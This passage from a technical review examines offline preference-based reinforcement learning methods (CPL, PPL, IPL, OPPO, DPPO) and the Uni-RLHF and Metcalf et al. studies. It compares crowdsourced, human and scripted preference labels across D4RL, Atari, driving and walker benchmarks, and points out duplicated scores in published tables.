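Knox and colleagues tested which formula describes people better by collecting human preferences in a grid world, a simulated environment in which an agent moves from square to square. Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward, and the reward functions learned with it produced policies that better fit people's interests. The researchers also proved that unlimited labels generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the one behind the labels, which summed reward doesn't guarantee.

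Judging by regret demands more of the labeller, who has to recognize good behaviour and judge what could still happen after the clip. This is harder for a robot with many joints than for an agent on a grid. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that people use regret is weaker where they have less expertise. They also suspect that training and the labelling interface can influence whether people judge decisions or outcomes. Their result is good evidence against treating summed reward as the default, but it doesn't establish that labellers of robot clips use regret.

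### CPL and its expert teacher

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use regret to remove the reward model. They work in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. In that version, the advantage of an action, meaning how much better or worse it is than the state's value, has a simple relation to the best policy:

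$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed. A segment therefore has low regret if the best policy would probably have taken the same actions. CPL puts the policy it is training in place of $\pi^*$ and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \exp\, \lambda\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

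This raises the probability of actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones. As in DPPO, $\lambda$ is below 1 and keeps the policy near the recorded actions. Without it, the policy could give most of its probability to an unrecorded action and still fit every label.

The main experiments use six Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with 2,500 episodes per task from half-trained policies. To label the data, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues trained an expert with soft actor-critic, an online algorithm, until it succeeded every time. They then computed each segment's regret from the expert's value estimates and the task reward, and labeled the segment with less regret as preferred.

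These labels are a circular test of CPL because the teacher follows the same preference model that the learner assumes. In theory, the teacher ranks segments by how probable their actions are under the expert, and CPL trains a policy to rank them the same way. The experiment can show that CPL recovers good behaviour when its assumption holds, but not whether human labels satisfy that assumption. The labels also contain information from an agent that has already solved the task, and that information would not be available where preference learning is needed.

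Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues expect regret labels to help the MR rather than put it at a disadvantage. If the MR fits these labels perfectly, the reward it learns is the advantage, which has the same best policy as the task reward and gives guidance at every step. This is a reasonable defence of the baseline, but it depends on an accurate fit and does not show how either method would do with other labels.

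With 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. It did even better when the teacher compared every pair among 2,500 segments (about 3.1 million comparisons). When learning from images, CPL was 1.6 times as fast as the reward-model baseline and had 2.1 million parameters instead of 9.6 million, advantages that don't depend on who made the labels.

### Three methods on the same human labels

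Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues also tested CPL on Kim and colleagues' labels. They had only 100 or 500 labeled pairs, so they trained a predictor to label more, as DPPO does. They retrained the Preference Transformer with its original code and trained an MR with Hejna and Sadigh's code, but without data augmentation. The table compares OPPO, DPPO and CPL with the different runs of the baselines.

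| Method | hopper-medium-replay | hopper-medium-expert | walker2d-medium-replay | walker2d-medium-expert | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 93.1 | 107.8 | 74.9 | 106.4 | 95.6 |
| DPPO | 73.2 | 107.2 | 50.9 | 108.6 | 85.0 |
| CPL | 72.4 | 109.1 | 48.3 | 109.2 | 84.8 |
| Preference Transformer, first published | 84.5 | 69.0 | 71.3 | 110.1 | 83.7 |
| Preference Transformer, run for DPPO | 59.7 | 67.8 | 43.3 | 109.8 | 70.2 |
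| Preference Transformer, run for CPL | 78.9 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 110.2 | 88.1 |
| MR, run for CPL | 60.2 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 99.9 | 80.1 |
| MR, retuned by Hejna and Sadigh | 70.2 | 103.0 | 68.8 | 109.1 | 87.8 |

CPL beat its own MR baseline by 4.7 points on average but trailed the transformer by about 3. The retuned MR, which used augmentation, scored higher than both CPL and DPPO. The comparison favors CPL, because its scores are the peak of the average learning curve, while Hejna and Sadigh reported final scores.

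All three reward-model-free methods scored at least 107 on hopper-medium-expert, where the baselines vary most. Half of that dataset is expert behaviour, so a method that imitates preferred segments can do well once it can tell the two halves apart. IQL's scores on this dataset vary widely even when it is trained on the task reward, so the gain may come from avoiding IQL.

CPL did worst on walker2d-medium-replay, 23 points below its MR. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues suggest that these labels don't follow regret closely. Kim and colleagues told them that a single user had made the labels using rules planned in advance.

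But the rules may not explain CPL's low score. DPPO, which doesn't assume regret, scored 50.9 on this dataset, close to CPL's 48.3, and CPL uses DPPO's code and preference predictor. Both methods copy whole segments that the predictor prefers, which may suit this dataset badly because its segments come from many stages of training and a preferred segment can still contain many poor actions.

### Policy labels and less accurate regret

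Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object that CPL's version of regret ignores who produced the segment. It evaluates every action as if the best policy would take over afterwards. They instead use the value of the action if the policy that made the recording, $\pi_b$, carries on. Negative regret then becomes, up to the factor $\alpha$,

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \bar D(\pi_b \,\Vert\, \pi;\, s_t, a_t)$$

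The first term is CPL's. The second, $\bar D$, measures how much $\pi_b$ differs from the learned policy $\pi$ in the states that follow. Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) estimates this from the next few steps of the segment. With zero lookahead steps, PPL is the same as CPL.

The method needs to know which policy produced each segment. Where this is unknown, Cho and colleagues treat the recorded actions as the choices of a deterministic policy. This made little difference when all the data came from similar policies, but it hurt performance much more when they mixed data from policies of different quality, where knowing the source policy should matter most.

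The labels again come from the estimated regret of an expert that always succeeds, and the main experiments include no human labels. Cho and colleagues used recordings from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues but left out a step that makes the expert's value estimates more accurate on those recordings. They say this may have made their labels noisier, though every method received the same labels. The table gives average success rates in percent over six Meta-World tasks.

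| Recordings and comparisons | Imitation of preferred segments | MR with IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, all pairs | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| One source, one comparison per segment | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed sources, all pairs | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed sources, one comparison per segment | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

CPL trailed the MR in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and on average it also did worse than imitating the preferred segments. In its own paper, CPL had beaten the same kind of baseline on most tasks. Cho and colleagues' experiment did not reproduce that advantage, although it used the same teacher model and nominally the same recordings. The cause could be the labels or some other difference in how they trained CPL. Human labels would depart further from CPL's assumption.

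PPL's gain over MR averages 5.5 percentage points, and the bin-picking task accounts for about 60% of the net gain. PPL beat MR in only 14 of the 24 combinations, although Cho and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms the other methods.

### IPL with labels computed from D4RL rewards

IPL's published comparison used human labels, but Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested IPL with computed labels in *Binary Reward Labeling*. Their own method skips the reward model. It gives every step of a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected segment −1, then runs an ordinary offline algorithm. They prove that these are the best-fitting rewards between −1 and 1 if no step appears in more than one segment.

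Xu and colleagues cut 20-step segments from nine D4RL datasets and rescaled the task rewards to between −1 and 1. They drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so their labels sometimes favor the segment with less reward, unlike those from the deterministic scripted teacher.

| Method | Total over nine datasets | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Offline algorithm with the task reward | 764.7 | 85.0 |
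| Binary reward labeling | 586.9 | 65.2 |
| MR | 506.0 | 56.2 |
| IPL | 350.8 | 39.0 |

IPL came last even though it had more data. The other methods trained only on the labelled segments, but Xu and colleagues also gave IPL the whole original dataset, without rewards, to avoid underestimating it. Since they drew the labelled segments at random from that dataset, the extra data should have been of similar quality.

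The offline algorithm may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues combined their method with four algorithms, two of which learn a model of the environment. IPL is built on IQL. On halfcheetah-medium, their run with the task reward scored 98.1, about twice the 47.4 that IQL usually gets, so IPL probably could not have matched it there.

That doesn't explain the Hopper results. IPL scored 28.4 on hopper-medium-expert and 7.5 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 74.5 and 73.6 in Hejna and Sadigh's experiments with human labels. When Xu and colleagues added more labels, the other methods improved but IPL barely did, which suggests that a shortage of preference information wasn't the main problem. One possible cause is poorly suited settings, since the segments were much shorter than the 64-step windows Hejna and Sadigh used.

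### Label sources and baselines compared

Gains in this table are average differences from the named baseline, in normalized points or percentage points of success.

| Method and test | Label source | Baseline and its origin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO, nine D4RL datasets | Scripted, 50,000 per dataset | Decision Transformer with learned reward, newly run | +3.9 |
| OPPO, Hopper and Walker2d | Author labels from Kim and colleagues | Preference Transformer, copied | +11.8 |
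| OPPO, robot arm | Author labels from Kim and colleagues | Preference Transformer, copied | +14.2 |
| DPPO, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah | Author labels, partly new | Preference Transformer, re-run with default settings | +11.0 |
| DPPO, pen | Author labels from Kim and colleagues | Preference Transformer, re-run with default settings | +27.7 |
| DPPO, Kitchen | New author labels | Preference Transformer, re-run with default settings | +6.9 |
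| CPL, Meta-World | Regret of a trained expert | MR, re-run | Ahead on most tasks |
| CPL, Hopper and Walker2d | Author labels from Kim and colleagues | MR, re-run without augmentation | +4.7 |
| PPL, Meta-World | Regret of a trained expert | MR, re-run | +5.5 |
| Binary reward labeling, nine D4RL datasets | Drawn at random from task rewards | MR, newly run | +9.0 |
| IPL, nine D4RL datasets | Drawn at random from task rewards | MR, newly run | −17.2 |

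OPPO, DPPO and CPL have shown gains on human labels, while PPL and binary reward labeling have shown gains only on computed labels. Researchers, not recruited workers, provided all of the human labels, and they wrote down their criteria first. Only the CPL experiment included an MR trained on the human labels. Of the three methods tested on human labels, only OPPO has a higher average on Hopper and Walker2d than the retuned MR, with a difference of 7.8 points. Almost three-quarters of that difference comes from hopper-medium-replay, where the MR's average probably includes one failed run.

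## Uni-RLHF and its labels from about 100 paid workers

Researchers provided all the human labels behind the gains of OPPO, DPPO and CPL. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yifu Yuan, Jianye Hao and colleagues paid crowdworkers instead. They released the labels with baseline scores for three offline algorithms on 24 D4RL datasets, using both crowdsourced and scripted labels.

### How the workers labelled the clips

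The roughly 100 workers were aged 18 to 45 and came from many professions, and none had a background in reinforcement learning or robotics research. Each received a task description, written criteria and five comparisons that the researchers had already labelled and explained. For Atari games, the researchers asked workers to play for at least ten minutes before labelling.

The criteria for Walker2d start with the task reward in words, which is to move as far to the right as possible and use little energy. An abnormal gait or an approaching fall counts more than distance. Kim and colleagues used the same rule, with the same examples of slipping and walking on one leg. Because the new workers applied largely the same standard, their labels are weak evidence of what people without robotics training would want from a walking robot if nobody told them what to prefer.

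| Tasks | Datasets | Pairs per dataset | Steps per segment | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 9 | 2,000 | 200 | 4 seconds |
| AntMaze | 6 | 2,000 | 200 | 4 seconds |
| Adroit (pen, door, hammer) | 6 | 2,000 | 50 | 3.3 seconds |
| Driving | 3 | 2,000 | 50 | 3.3 seconds |
| Atari games | 5 | 2,000 | 40 | 2 seconds |
| A walking robot, compared on five attributes | 1 | 4,000 | 200 | 4 seconds |

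Yuan, Hao and colleagues describe the release as more than 15 million steps, which fits the number of recorded steps in the clips. The release has 62,000 pairs, or roughly 620 per worker if one person judged each pair. Kim and colleagues had far fewer pairs. Their 100 pairs covered at most 1% of hopper-medium-expert, while 2,000 pairs of longer segments can cover up to 40% of that dataset.

Uni-RLHF stores each comparison as the two segments and the answer, without the worker's identity, so nobody can check whether a few careless people gave most of the odd answers. The researchers also don't mention having several workers judge the same pair, which would be needed to calculate how often workers agree. The D4RL recordings include the task reward, so it should be easy to calculate how often the labels agree with a scripted teacher, but the paper doesn't report this.

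### The filter and the 98% agreement

To catch bad labels, Yuan, Hao and colleagues included a small set of pairs with expert answers and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They also checked answers during the work and rewrote task descriptions where workers had problems. They don't state the threshold or the share of labels they discarded.

The researchers tested this procedure on a left turn at an intersection in SMARTS, a driving simulator, and labelled 300 segments themselves. Five workers labelled 100 segments in each of three settings: with only the task description, with the five worked examples added, and with the filter added as well. Agreement with the researchers' labels rose with each addition and reached 98%.

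Some of the increase in agreement from the last step is automatic, because the filter removes labels for disagreeing with experts and the test then measures agreement with experts. Suppose eight workers agree with the researchers 97% of the time and two agree 60% of the time, for an average of 89.6%. Dropping the two raises the average to 97% without anyone getting better at judging clips. Practice may also have helped if the same five people went through the settings in order.

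Agreement is also easy to reach on a left turn. Workers compared the cars first on whether they reached the endpoint, then on whether they stayed on the road without a collision, and finally on speed, with the faster car preferred. They could call a tie if the average speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. For Hopper, workers had to decide whether a landing looked "unstable", which leaves much more to their own judgement. Yuan, Hao and colleagues report no agreement figure for any D4RL task, so we can't tell from the 98% how closely the Hopper or AntMaze labels match the researchers' own judgement.

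Filtering also changes what the labels represent. Workers fail the check if they click at random, but also if they watch carefully and prefer a fast, ugly gait. The remaining labels are those that matched the researchers' own standard. This makes them a reasonable model of a managed labelling project, where an employer writes the instructions and checks the work, but a poor model of a public whose members want different things. A method that handles these labels well may still fail on unfiltered ones.

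### Scores on D4RL with three algorithms

The baselines follow the usual two stages. The Markovian reward model (MR) is a set of three small networks whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. The alternative is a single transformer based on Kim and colleagues' design. The experiments train policies with IQL, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and TD3BC. TD3BC trains a policy to choose high-value actions, with an added term that pulls it towards the recorded actions.

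The algorithm code comes from a public library that *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022) describes and benchmarks. The task-reward scores in *Uni-RLHF* match the published CORL scores almost everywhere, so they are probably copies. They are averages over four seeds, while the scores in the other columns are averages over three. "MuJoCo", the name of a physics simulator, refers here to the nine Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah datasets.

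| Algorithm | Tasks | Task reward | MR, scripted | Transformer, scripted | MR, crowdsourced | Transformer, crowdsourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | MuJoCo | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| IQL | AntMaze | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| IQL | Adroit | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| CQL | MuJoCo | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| CQL | AntMaze | 50.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
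| CQL | Adroit | 2.1 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC | MuJoCo | 76.4 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| TD3BC | AntMaze | 19.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| TD3BC | Adroit | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

With IQL and the MR, average scores were 0.4 points lower with crowdsourced labels than with scripted ones on MuJoCo, 3.0 lower on AntMaze and 4.1 lower on Adroit. Yuan, Hao and colleagues conclude that crowdsourced labels are competitive in most environments. In their slides for *Uni-RLHF*, they make the stronger claim of "comparable or even superior results in most environments". "Comparable" is fair for the IQL averages, but crowdsourced labels gave the higher IQL score with the MR on only 9 of 24 datasets.

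The researchers suggest that scripted labels are shortsighted, while people judge a clip with the whole task in mind. The Walker2d sprint that ends in a fall is an example. If this effect were large in D4RL, though, crowdsourced labels should beat scripted ones on Walker2d and Hopper more often than they do. With IQL and MR, they won on two of the six datasets for those tasks.

### Close averages and distant scores

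The MuJoCo averages of 73.7 and 73.3 are close because two large differences on Hopper nearly cancel. The table shows IQL scores for the datasets where the label source mattered most.

| Dataset | MR, scripted | MR, crowdsourced | Difference | Transformer, crowdsourced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 70.1 ± 14.3 | 87.1 ± 6.1 | +17.0 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 107.7 ± 3.8 | 94.3 ± 7.4 | −13.4 | 111.4 ± 0.4 |
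| antmaze-large-play | 40.8 ± 4.9 | 49.9 ± 9.0 | +9.1 | 44.6 ± 8.2 |
| antmaze-large-diverse | 49.2 ± 6.0 | 22.0 ± 11.9 | −27.3 | 29.7 ± 9.4 |
| pen-expert | 132.9 ± 4.6 | 120.2 ± 14.8 | −12.7 | 122.4 ± 11.9 |
| hammer-expert | 127.4 ± 0.2 | 91.2 ± 62.3 | −36.2 | 126.5 ± 2.1 |

With three seeds, the 17-point gain on hopper-medium-replay is 1.9 standard errors, and the loss on antmaze-large-diverse is 3.5. Three runs give only a crude estimate of the spread, so both figures are rough. Crowdsourced labels score 2.7 points below scripted ones on the eight MuJoCo datasets other than hopper-medium-replay.

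The results on the two large mazes repeat a pattern from Kim and colleagues' experiments, where the transformer also gained on large-play and lost heavily on large-diverse when human labels replaced scripted ones. Different people made the labels for *Uni-RLHF*, which is some evidence that the pattern comes from how people judge these recordings and not from one unusual set of labels. However, the transformer in *Uni-RLHF* doesn't show the pattern, since its scores barely change with the label source on either maze.

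Almost the whole Adroit gap between scripted and crowdsourced labels comes from hammer-expert. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would produce its mean of 91.2 and standard deviation of 62.3, so one failed run can account for the gap. It is also unclear which labels the hammer-expert runs used. The released crowdsourced data cover the human and cloned versions of the pen, door and hammer tasks, but the expert versions appear in neither the dataset list nor the workers' instructions.

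### Is the transformer better on average?

Yuan, Hao and colleagues write that the transformer trained on crowdsourced labels is more stable than the MR and performs better on average, especially where rewards are sparse. They suggest that the transformer captures key events in a clip, as people do.

The claim about averages holds in eight of the nine rows of the results table, but the lead depends heavily on the algorithm. Over all 24 datasets, the transformer leads by 9.3 points with TD3BC, 6.1 with CQL and 0.3 with IQL. With IQL, it trails by 4.2 points on MuJoCo but leads by 0.2 on AntMaze and 4.8 on Adroit. Most of the Adroit lead again comes from the MR's failed run on hammer-expert.

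The claim about sparse rewards depends on the CQL results. In AntMaze, which has the clearest sparse reward in the benchmark, the transformer leads by 13.1 points with CQL, but by only 1.7 with TD3BC and 0.2 with IQL.

In *Uni-RLHF*, the MR scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7 on hopper-medium-replay with IQL. Kim and colleagues had found nearly the reverse on the same dataset. The transformer's three runs in *Uni-RLHF* had a standard deviation of 0.8, so all three must have ended near 22.7, and one bad seed can't explain the low score. On this dataset alone, the two papers support opposite conclusions about whether modeling human labels requires memory.

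The ranking of reward models changes most clearly with the label source under TD3BC. On MuJoCo, the MR scored 11.5 points higher than the transformer with scripted labels and 19.9 points lower with crowdsourced ones. This 31-point swing has a standard error of about 6, so variation between seeds is unlikely to explain it. A researcher who had tested only with a scripted teacher would have picked the wrong reward model for these workers' labels. With IQL, the MR led by about 4 points with either label source, so the same researcher would have picked the right one.

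The MR averages three networks and the transformer is a single network, so the models differ in more than whether they have memory. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, unlike Hejna and Sadigh, didn't retune the MR for each kind of label, so the swing in TD3BC's results could reflect settings that happened to suit scripted labels.

### Tasks that can't tell the labels apart

Some of the 24 datasets contribute almost nothing to these comparisons. With IQL, every method, including training on the task reward, scored below 7 on the human and cloned versions of the door and hammer tasks. With TD3BC, every method scored below 4 on 11 datasets, including all four medium and large mazes. When the task reward doesn't produce a working policy, a low score with crowdsourced labels isn't evidence against the labels.

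Expert data cause the opposite problem, because a policy can score well by imitating them without any reward. Tarasov and colleagues also trained a policy by plain imitation, and it scored 105.4 on door-expert and 126.8 on hammer-expert. Over the nine Adroit datasets, imitation averages 52.3, while IQL with crowdsourced labels averages 49.3 with the MR and 54.1 with the transformer. Two thousand comparisons per dataset therefore gave little or no improvement over copying the recordings. Yuan, Hao and colleagues avoided the expert data in Atari for this reason.

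Imitation averages 50.4 on MuJoCo and 17.2 on AntMaze, compared with 73.3 and 55.9 for IQL with crowdsourced labels. Part of that gain may occur even without the labels, since Li and colleagues showed that offline algorithms can beat imitation on Hopper with a wrong reward. *Uni-RLHF* has no zero-reward runs to show how much of the gain depends on the labels. On halfcheetah-medium, imitation scored 42.4 and the MR with crowdsourced labels scored 43.3, so there was hardly any gain.

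CQL scored 40.2 on Adroit with crowdsourced labels and 2.1 with the task reward, but this may not mean that learned rewards are better. The whole difference comes from the three expert datasets, where CQL with the task reward scored about zero. Imitation solves these datasets, so the task reward can hardly explain the failure. Tarasov and colleagues found CQL "extremely sensitive" to its settings, and the learned rewards, which lie between −1 and 1, may simply have suited those settings better.

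Yuan, Hao and colleagues mention CQL's collapse on hopper-medium-replay in connection with crowdsourced labels. With the MR, CQL scored 1.8 on those labels and 2.1 on scripted ones. The workers' mistakes can't be the cause, because CQL also collapsed with the scripted teacher, which makes no mistakes.

### Atari games

Crowdsourced labels did better outside D4RL. For five Atari games, the researchers trained a reward network on images and then trained a discrete-action version of CQL. The table gives raw game scores.

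| Game | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Yuan, Hao and colleagues write that crowdsourced labels consistently outperformed scripted ones. The mean with crowdsourced labels is higher in all five games, but the difference is clear only in Breakout, where it is almost five standard errors. In Qbert it is suggestive, at a little over two standard errors, and in Boxing, Enduro and Pong it is less than a third of one.

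Uni-RLHF attributes the advantage of human labels to people noticing details of the game that a simple reward misses. This is less obvious than it sounds, because the instructions for Breakout, Enduro and Qbert told workers to prefer the clip that scores more, which is also the scripted teacher's rule. A more specific reason may be that the clips are short. In two seconds of Breakout, the ball may not hit a single brick, and two clips without a hit have the same total reward, so the scripted teacher has no basis for choosing between them. A person who has played the game can see that one paddle is about to miss the ball. If that is what happened, the advantage of human labels depends on the combination of sparse scoring and short clips, and a scripted teacher with longer clips might recover much of it.

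### Driving

The three driving tasks are cruising on a straight road, coping with cars that cut in, and making the left turn. The recordings combine 800 trips by a middling agent with 200 by an expert one. Yuan, Hao and colleagues trained IQL on these recordings with each source of reward. The table gives the success rate, which is the percentage of trips in which the car reached its destination.

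| Task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowdsourced labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 71 ± 3 | 55 ± 1 | 62 ± 3 |
| Left turn | 53 ± 3 | 52 ± 3 | 70 ± 3 |
| Cut-in | 85 ± 4 | 81 ± 3 | 80 ± 3 |
| Average | 70 | 63 | 71 |

Three-quarters of the crowdsourced labels' net gain over scripted labels comes from the left-turn task, which the researchers had used to test their labelling procedure. On the other two tasks, crowdsourced labels did worse than the task reward.

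Unlike the D4RL scores, success isn't measured by the reward that generated the scripted labels. That reward is a sum of eight terms, which the researchers adjusted several times. It adds 1 point per metre driven, subtracts 0.3 per time step, and subtracts 40 for a collision. Suppose that in one 50-step segment, which is five seconds of driving, a car covers 50 metres and then hits the car in front, while in another segment a car waits for the road to clear. Leaving aside the lane terms, the first segment scores 50 − 15 − 40 = −5 and the second scores −15, so a scripted teacher would choose the crash. The workers' criteria rule out that choice because they put avoiding collisions before speed.

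Yuan, Hao and colleagues show two drives that fit this explanation. The policy trained on the task reward fails to brake and hits the car ahead, while the one trained on crowdsourced labels stops, waits and completes the turn. But the scripted teacher's disregard for what happens after a clip ends can't be the whole explanation, because IQL with the task reward, which does take account of it, succeeded no more often than IQL with scripted labels. The reward function is probably a bad guide to success on this task. One of its terms looks wrong as printed, because the bonus for stopping within 20 metres of the goal grows with the distance from the goal.

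The workers' criteria put reaching the endpoint first, and the success rate measures the same thing. The left-turn result is therefore good evidence that ranked criteria in plain language can specify a driving goal better than a hand-tuned sum. It is weaker evidence that the labels needed human judgment, because a program could apply most of those criteria too.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues describe the resulting policy as more conservative. It was slower than the policy trained on the task reward on the cruise task, at 12.6 against 13.7 metres per second, but slightly faster on the left turn.

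### A test judged by people

Yuan, Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their main experiments still score policies with predefined rewards, which may not exist in practice. In a smaller experiment without such rewards, workers compared clips of a walking robot on speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and how human the movement looked. The researchers trained a policy that accepts a target level for each attribute, and recorded it at three target levels of human likeness.

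Five people then watched the three clips without knowing the levels. All five identified the most human-looking clip, and four identified the least human-looking one. No task reward measures human likeness, so it is the kind of goal that would require preference learning. But the test used only three clips, with levels far apart (0.1, 0.6 and 1), so it can confirm only that the policy responds to the setting in the right direction.

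### Copied entries in the tables

Several scores printed in *Uni-RLHF* belong to other experiments. The three Walker2d entries for TD3BC with the task reward are 80.91, 82.15 and 111.72, but the full results in the appendix give the same means and standard deviations for IQL. Tarasov and colleagues published TD3BC scores of 82.71, 85.62 and 110.03. With those scores, the nine MuJoCo rows average 76.45, which matches the average printed in *Uni-RLHF*. The printed rows average 76.05, so the error is in the rows rather than the average. The conference version still contains it.

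The difference is at most 3.5 points on any dataset and changes no conclusion. Another duplicate matters more, because the IQL score for the transformer with scripted labels on hopper-medium-replay, 64.42 ± 21.52, is identical to TD3BC's score with the task reward. The printed MuJoCo average for that IQL column is lower than its rows imply, and would fit a score of about 59 if the other rows are correct. The transformer's scripted-label score on this dataset is therefore uncertain, but the drop to 22.7 with crowdsourced labels would be large from either 64.42 or 59.

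Duplicate scores also affect Uni-RLHF's test of three rules for choosing which pairs to label. Workers labelled 100 new pairs for each rule, and the researchers trained the MR and IQL on them. On antmaze-medium-diverse, the score for random selection is identical to CQL's score with the full 2,000 pairs, and the score for a rule based on uncertain predictions is identical to IQL's. This makes the AntMaze half of the test unusable until someone finds the original numbers.

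The Hopper half has no such duplicates. On hopper-medium-replay, choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed gave 63.3, compared with 42.8 for random choice. Shin and colleagues found no such advantage with human labels, perhaps because they could use only existing labels. Here the workers labeled new pairs that the method had picked, so the result supports that explanation, but it comes from one dataset and three runs.

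Later papers have reused both the labels and the scores. *Code for In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its reward model on 2,000 crowdsourced pairs for hopper-medium-replay. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper on diffusion-based rewards, reuses the recorded *Uni-RLHF* scores as baselines. Other researchers have added artificial errors to the same labels, and their scores for the MR differ widely from the ones here.

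## Fifty human labels per comparison, set against a scripted teacher

*Uni-RLHF* has only one answer for each pair of clips, so a single careless worker can decide a label. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues had 50 people judge every pair and kept the most common answer. They trained policies on these majority labels and on scripted ones.

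This is online learning, in which the robot keeps producing new behaviour during training, and the tasks come from the DeepMind Control suite, not D4RL. The results are still relevant to offline data, because the reward model learns from pairs of clips in the same way and people judge a clip without knowing whether the robot is still learning. The ten rounds of labelling also cover behaviour from near-random to competent, much as D4RL's datasets do. The scores don't transfer to offline learning, because an online policy can end up behaving very differently from the labelled clips.

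Christiano and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2017. On most of their simulated robots, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient. But they trained with human labels only once per task, so they couldn't separate the effect of the labels from chance variation between training runs.

### Ten rounds of labelling

The robot is a two-legged walker that has to stand, walk or run. For each task, Metcalf and colleagues used soft actor-critic to train policies for 500,000 steps on the task reward, a reward learned from scripted labels or one learned from majority labels. Labelling began after 10,000 steps of exploration and continued every 20,000 steps until step 190,000.

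In each round, participants judged 200 pairs of clips, which Metcalf and colleagues had picked because several reward models gave different predictions for them. The participants could choose either clip, call them equally good or answer "cannot tell". The researchers discarded pairs where "cannot tell" won the vote, at most 27 in any round, and used 100 of the rest to update the reward model.

The 2,033 participants gave about 280,000 answers. That is roughly enough for one set of 200 pairs per round on each task, so the ten human-trained runs must have shared their labelled pairs. But Metcalf and colleagues drew ten random subsets of 100 pairs from each set, so their results include some of the variation between sets of labels that Kim and colleagues' eight seeds leave out.

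### Results before and after the last round

The normalized return in this study differs from D4RL's normalized score. It is the task reward a policy collects divided by the task reward that a policy trained directly on that reward collects at the same point in training, averaged over a period of training. A value of 1 means equal performance.

| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
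| Up to the last round (0–190,000 steps) | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round (190,000–500,000 steps) | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Separate test, first-round labels only | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

Until the last round, the label source made a difference of at most 0.02. After that round, the scripted labels did better on all three tasks, and stand accounted for two-thirds of the combined gap. The task with the highest normalized return was stand with scripted labels and walk with human labels.

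The separate test compares the two label sources most directly, because both labeled the same pairs. Metcalf and colleagues trained a reward model on each set of first-round labels, then trained the policy for another 20,000 steps. Human labels did better on all three tasks. The value of 1.01 doesn't mean the robot could run, because the policy trained on the task reward had also had very little training by then. The paper gives only averages for this test, so the 0.05 lead on run could be noise.

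Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels did better here because they include ties. Early clips mostly show a robot flailing, and the scripted teacher never labeled a pair as a tie, so a reward model trained on its labels is trained to fit tiny differences as if they were real preferences. A scripted teacher that labels a pair as a tie when the clips' total rewards are close would test this explanation.

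### Agreement with the scripted teacher

In the first round, the majority label matched the scripted one on 75% of pairs for walk, 71% for stand and 58% for run. Every human tie counts as a mismatch. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) report that the crowdsourced labels in *Uni-RLHF* agree with the task reward at similar rates, 73% on halfcheetah-medium-replay and 64% on hopper-medium-replay.

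Metcalf and colleagues plot agreement in the later rounds but don't give percentages. Agreement dropped sharply in the second round for stand and run, and less for walk. In the last two rounds, it fell for walk but rose slightly for the other two tasks. Over all of training, it was highest for walk and lowest for stand.

They conclude that human and scripted labels can produce similar policies without agreeing closely. Run supports this, with the lowest agreement in the first round but the smallest difference in performance. Stand is a counterexample, as it had the lowest agreement overall and by far the largest performance gap after the last round.

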